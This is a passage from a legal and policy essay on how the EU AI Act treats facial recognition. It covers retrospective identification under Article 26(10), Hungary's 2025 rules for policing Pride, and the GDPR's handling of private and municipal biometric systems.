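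Lawmakers added a separate ban to the final Act. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban has applied to both companies and public authorities since February 2025. It gave EDRi much of what it wanted on scraping, even though online spaces remain outside the definition of publicly accessible spaces. However, the ban targets the building of databases and does not expressly prohibit police from searching existing ones. Whether police may do so depends mainly on data protection law and the Act's rules for retrospective RBI.

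### The final Act's rules for recordings

Those rules are in Article 26(10), which had no counterpart in the 2021 draft. Police who use retrospective RBI to search for a suspect or convicted offender must request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. Giannini and Tas point out on Verfassungsblog that police can make the request afterwards without showing urgency, which they must show for live use. Police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

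Article 26(10) also prohibits untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person. As with live use, police may not make a decision that legally harms someone based on a match alone. If the authority refuses a request, police must stop the search and delete the data.

Under these rules, police could not run a whole protest through a database just to learn who had attended. But Article 26(10) has no list of serious offences, so police could search for the marchers who blocked the road if national law makes that a crime. The search that produced Mr H's name would probably need no authorisation because it would count as an initial identification, the stage at which a mistaken match first draws an innocent person into an investigation.

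The question of approval caused a dispute in January 2024, a month after negotiators reached a political deal. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reports a complaint by Svenja Hahn, a liberal German MEP. She said the legal text drafted by 22 December let police use retrospective facial recognition without court approval, which was not what the negotiators had agreed. The adopted wording partly supports her complaint, because the authorising body need not be a court and the first identification of a suspect needs no approval. Other searches for suspects do require approval.

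None of these rules applies yet. The high-risk requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include retrospective RBI. Until then, police who search recordings are still bound by national law and the Law Enforcement Directive, but not by the Act's provisions on authorisation, logging and confirmation by two people. The ban on live use already applies, so in late 2026 the gap between the rules for live and retrospective use is even wider than the lawmakers intended.

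### Hungary's law as a test of the line

The Hungarian amendments of March 2025 show how much this difference can matter. They made attending a banned assembly an infraction, a minor offence that carries a fine. They also let the authorities use facial recognition for every infraction, whereas previously the offence had to carry a custodial sentence.

EDRi's legal analysis describes two procedures for searching the system. In the standard one, staff at the national forensic institute run the search, and two experts must independently agree on a match. For infractions, police can connect to the institute's system directly and submit a still image. The software compares it with templates made from identity card, passport and driving licence photographs and returns codes for the five closest matches. The officers then decide which of the five may be the suspect.

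A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the legality of using facial recognition at Pride would depend on whether police used it in real time or afterwards. None of the exceptions for live use covers attending a banned march. A spokesperson told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the rules on later recognition did not yet apply. Police could therefore have broken the AI Act by identifying a marcher on the spot, but not by using the same picture and database to fine them a few days later. Data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still have applied in both cases.

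EDRi argues that the Hungarian system is real-time because officers can take a still from police video and get a result while the protest is still under way. It inferred this from the legislation and filed a freedom of information request to check. The argument shows that police could use the system live, but not that they have. EDRi's criticism of the law itself is stronger. Under the final Act, a country may authorise live use only within the exceptions, and the wording of the Hungarian law does not require police to wait until the protest is over.

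Hungary might also argue that the ban applies only to criminal offences and that an infraction is not one. EDRi replies that the EU's Court of Justice considers an offence's nature and penalty as well as how national law classifies it, and that organisers of a banned assembly face up to a year in prison. If Hungary were right, people would have less protection from live identification over a trivial offence than over a serious one.

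No court had settled these questions before the government changed. Police banned Budapest Pride in 2025, but a crowd that the organisers put at 350,000 to 400,000 marched anyway. In June 2026, under the new government, police let the march go ahead although the law was still in force (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). In October, parliament removed the anti-LGBTQ restrictions from the child protection law (Meduza, 2026, *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions*). The ban on Pride had relied on those restrictions. The power to use facial recognition for every infraction comes from separate laws on infractions and facial image analysis, so changing the child protection law does not by itself remove it.

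## Companies and public authorities outside the ban

Article 5(1)(d) of the 2021 draft covered live remote biometric identification (RBI) only "for the purpose of law enforcement", a term the draft used for the work of police and other bodies with public powers to deal with crime. A supermarket that scanned every customer's face for known shoplifters would therefore not have broken Article 5, although police who ran the same system at the same door might have.

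The ban depended more on the purpose of live RBI than on who used it. Under recital 23, police fell outside the ban when they used live RBI for something other than law enforcement. Schools, transport companies and local councils also fell outside it, and none of them needed a national law or a judge's authorisation under the AI Act. Recital 24 left these uses to existing data protection law, though the draft's requirements for high-risk systems would still have applied.

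### Why the Commission relied on the GDPR

The Commission explained in its slides, *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, that it left other users out of the ban because they "must apply the GDPR containing a prohibition with exceptions". Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies. The Law Enforcement Directive contains no such prohibition. On paper, a supermarket was therefore already subject to a ban that did not cover the police, so it made some sense for the Commission to write a new one only for the police.

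Two of the exceptions in Article 9 matter most here:

- **Explicit consent.** The Dutch football club Heracles has tried a turnstile that recognises fans who choose to use it. Their pictures stay on their own phones.
- **Substantial public interest.** This needs a basis in EU or national law and must be proportionate. Dutch law allows biometric identification where security requires it, and the standard Dutch example is the protection of a nuclear power plant.

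Neither fits a camera that scans everyone at a shop entrance. In its 2023 guide to RBI, EDRi argued that people cannot freely consent to such a camera, because anyone who wants or needs to enter has to accept it. Catching shoplifters is also very different from protecting a nuclear plant.

This helps the Commission's case and exposes a tension in EDRi's. In August 2021, EDRi replied to the Commission that the GDPR's "wide exemptions" had already led to systematic violations of people's rights. Campaigners had made the same complaint in their open letter of 1 April. But if the exceptions, properly read, don't cover these systems, the main problem is that companies and councils rely on exceptions that don't apply to them and regulators do too little about it, rather than that the exceptions are too wide. EDRi made this argument as well, and the evidence for it is better.

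### The study of Germany, the Netherlands and Poland

Much of that evidence comes from Montag, Mcleod and colleagues' *A Legal Analysis of Biometric Mass Surveillance Practices in Germany, the Netherlands, and Poland*, which EDRi published on 7 July 2021. Six students from the Edinburgh International Justice Initiative collected cases from press reports, court decisions and official documents, and Jakubowska led the project for EDRi. The students point out that they are not lawyers. They looked for worrying deployments rather than a representative sample, so their work is better evidence that such systems were in use than of how common they were.

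The Dutch chapter has the most to offer on companies and councils.

| User | Whom the system looked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jumbo supermarket, Alphen aan den Rijn | Past shoplifters and banned customers | The owner switched it off in December 2019; the regulator issued a formal warning a year later |
| Gambling House, Amsterdam | Banned visitors | The casino dropped its Chinese supplier, Hikvision, after controversy, and found the alternatives too expensive |
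| FC Den Bosch | Banned fans and people filmed during incidents | The club wrongly banned and fined a fan, then accepted that it had the wrong man |
| RET, Rotterdam's transport company | 57 people banned from public transport | A one-year trial that began in 2010 never officially ended, though newer trams lack the system |
| Municipalities, at a carnival | People banned from the event | The system found ten people; its users called it a "luxury" |

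These systems scanned large numbers of people to find very few, which worsens the base-rate problem. RET was looking for 57 people in a city of roughly 620,000. Montag and colleagues conclude that most of the private deployments were disproportionate and that the municipal ones were probably illegal. Given how narrow the exceptions are, their conclusion seems right for the cameras that scanned everyone, but less obviously so for voluntary systems such as the one at Heracles.

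The German and Polish cases have less to do with this objection. In Hamburg, the data protection authority found that police had no legal basis for running facial recognition on about 17 terabytes of pictures and recorded video connected with the G20 summit. In Poland, police used a quarantine app with facial recognition to check on people at home, and according to EDRi's *Booklet*, the article that announced the study, they kept visiting some people after their quarantine had ended. This may well have been an abuse, but a ban on RBI in public places would not have covered it. In the same article, Jakubowska warned that biometric mass surveillance treats each person as suspicious until "proven" innocent, a description that fits the supermarket case better than the quarantine app.

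### Whether regulators stopped such systems

The study's Dutch chapter covers shops, casinos, clubs and transport companies, but it reports a regulator's decision against only one of them, Jumbo. The case can be used to argue either that the GDPR is enough to restrain companies or that it isn't. When the shop wanted to turn its cameras back on, the Dutch authority stated plainly that facial recognition is a disproportionate way to prevent shoplifting, so the GDPR kept the system off. But the owner had first switched it off after heavy press coverage and questions in parliament. The authority then took a year to give its view, and it issued a warning rather than a fine.

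Regulators in Sweden and Spain had gone further. Sweden's authority issued its first GDPR fine over a small trial of facial recognition in a school, which shows that the GDPR could apply to public bodies even when they called a deployment a trial. In July 2021 the Spanish authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning shoppers' faces to find people whom courts had banned from its shops. Mercadona had started using the system the year before.

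All three regulators ruled against the user, which supports the Commission's view that the GDPR already prohibited such systems. But they ruled after the user had scanned people's faces, and a fine does not undo the scanning. EDRi described data protection authorities as "chasing after" dangerous systems to try to stop them, and blamed a serious lack of resources. Montag and colleagues found that Dutch enforcement was limited partly because the authority had little capacity.

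Some government agencies also ignored or fought warnings from data protection authorities, according to a study published by Greens/EFA (2021). Greens/EFA was campaigning for a ban at the time, but the Hamburg case is consistent with the study's account.

A second ban, in the AI Act, would have been simpler to enforce. Under the GDPR, a regulator has to examine whether people consented, whether national law recognises the public interest in question and whether something less intrusive would do. Under a flat ban, it would only have to show that someone was using live RBI in a public place, and a company's lawyers would have found it much harder to advise that the system might be legal. Regulators would still have had no more staff, and would still have learned of most systems only once the cameras were running. Easier enforcement is a good reason for a clearer rule, though a more modest one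 than EDRi's claim that the GDPR's exceptions were in effect permitting biometric mass surveillance.

### Sale, installation and export

A ban on use is likely to come late if the equipment is already installed. EDRi argued that three lawful activities would keep the necessary cameras, software and databases available: police use under the exceptions, searches of recorded footage, and everything done by companies and other authorities. The draft's other prohibitions covered putting a system on the market or into service as well as using it. For live RBI, the Commission banned only use, so the narrower wording was evidently deliberate.

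The Commission could hardly have banned the sale of live RBI while it kept the exceptions. If police may use live RBI to look for a kidnapped child, someone has to be allowed to sell it to them. The draft did regulate sales, by requiring developers to meet the high-risk requirements first. EDRi's objection is therefore strongest as part of its case for a ban without exceptions, and is hard to act on separately.

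Cologne shows what EDRi feared. From April 2016, police there installed 26 additional cameras around the main station and the cathedral, an area that includes doctors' practices, law firms and places of worship. Other police cameras cover a square with several LGBT+ venues. The study describes the city's cameras as "biometric-ready", meaning they can perform live facial recognition. In January 2021 the Cologne Administrative Court ordered police to stop filming one square, Breslauer Platz, and its side streets until it reached a final decision.

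EDRi wrote that authorities in Cologne had "deployed facial recognition systems" outside such places, but the study's account does not support that. It describes cameras that could run facial recognition, and the court order it reports concerned video surveillance. The accurate version is still useful to EDRi because it shows that the police would need to change little more than their software to use facial recognition, and that a court could use existing law to stop the filming itself.

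Police can also end up using cameras that private owners install. EDRi reported allegations that Dutch police had used financial incentives and manipulative design to get people to share footage from their own cameras for biometric analysis. If the allegations are true, a ban that depends on purpose has a weakness that a ban on the technology would not, because a camera bought for one purpose can easily be used for another.

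In January 2023, EDRi proposed wording to close the gap. The law would prohibit selling or putting into service any RBI system that is used, or "may be used", in publicly accessible spaces. This could cover software that recognises registered passengers at an airport kiosk, which EDRi accepts if it follows the GDPR, because such software could often search a crowd if connected to a different camera. A ban on systems *intended* for public places would spare the kiosk, but a seller could avoid it by marketing the product for offices and warehouses.

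EDRi also objected that the draft covered only AI sold, put into service or used in the EU. A European company could have developed a system for a use that was illegal in the EU and sold it to a government elsewhere. EDRi was right that the draft allowed this, which it called a contradiction of EU values. Before banning exports of live RBI systems, though, lawmakers would have had to ban their sale within the EU, since it would be odd to prohibit a company from selling abroad what it could legally sell at home.

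### The data protection authorities' opinion

EDRi's strongest support came from the authorities that enforce the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, commented on the draft in their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). They wrote that how intrusive a system is "does not necessarily depend on its purpose", and that private security use poses the same threats to privacy and data protection as police use. They therefore called for a general ban "in any context".

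The Commission had argued that a second ban was unnecessary because the GDPR already contained one, but the regulators in charge of that prohibition asked for the second ban anyway. They noted that nobody had worked out how to inform people properly when a system can identify them as they walk past. They also worried about how buyers would understand the high-risk category. A high-risk system would carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. EDPB-EDPS pointed out that the mark would not mean that using the system on people's data was lawful, though a shop manager could easily assume it did.

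The opinion matched most of what EDRi wanted. The authorities wanted the ban to cover companies as well as public bodies and to include large-scale remote identification online, and they criticised the distinction between live and later identification. In the passages on biometrics, however, they asked for a ban on *use* and did not take up EDRi's argument about sale and installation.

The authorities' wording went further than EDRi's own position in one respect. Read literally, a ban on any automated recognition of faces in publicly accessible spaces would stop people from unlocking their phones with their faces on a bus. EDRi adopted the wording in August 2021, but its 2023 guide treats phone unlocking as lawful with proper consent.

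### Non-police use in the final Act

Parliament's 2023 position would have extended the ban beyond law enforcement, but the negotiators restored the limit. The final Act still bans only the use of live RBI in publicly accessible spaces, and only for law enforcement. For everyone else, live RBI remains a high-risk system, if other law permits it at all. The high-risk requirements have been postponed, so a shop that installs live facial recognition has to comply with the GDPR but does not yet have to meet those requirements.

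Some of the Act's biometric bans do apply to companies. Besides the scraping ban, these cover emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and some kinds of biometric categorisation.

It is also not entirely clear which bodies count as "law enforcement". In EDRi's 2024 guide to the Act, Jakubowska cites legal scholar Douwe Korff's warning that the term could include other bodies with law enforcement tasks, such as banks checking for money laundering. A wider meaning would bring more users under the ban, but it could also let them claim its exceptions.

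Jakubowska makes a bolder argument about recital 39, in which lawmakers noted that data protection authorities had already issued "prohibition decisions" against RBI for other purposes. She concludes that the Act treats all such use as already banned, and that the GDPR's exceptions can never apply to it. But the recital records only that authorities have prohibited some systems, and the sentence before that describes the GDPR's prohibition as subject to limited exceptions. Jakubowska acknowledges elsewhere in the guide that the Act "does not ban" live use by anyone but the police. Still, the recital should be useful to anyone who complains about a supermarket's cameras, since it shows that lawmakers knew of these decisions and did not object to them.

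Article 5(5) of the final Act expressly allows stricter national laws on RBI. EDRi had worried in 2021 that a single set of EU rules might prevent countries from protecting people better than the Act did. The GDPR also lets countries add conditions on the use of biometric data. Jakubowska reads the Act as allowing a country to ban RBI for every user, including private companies, and her guide offers model wording for such a law.
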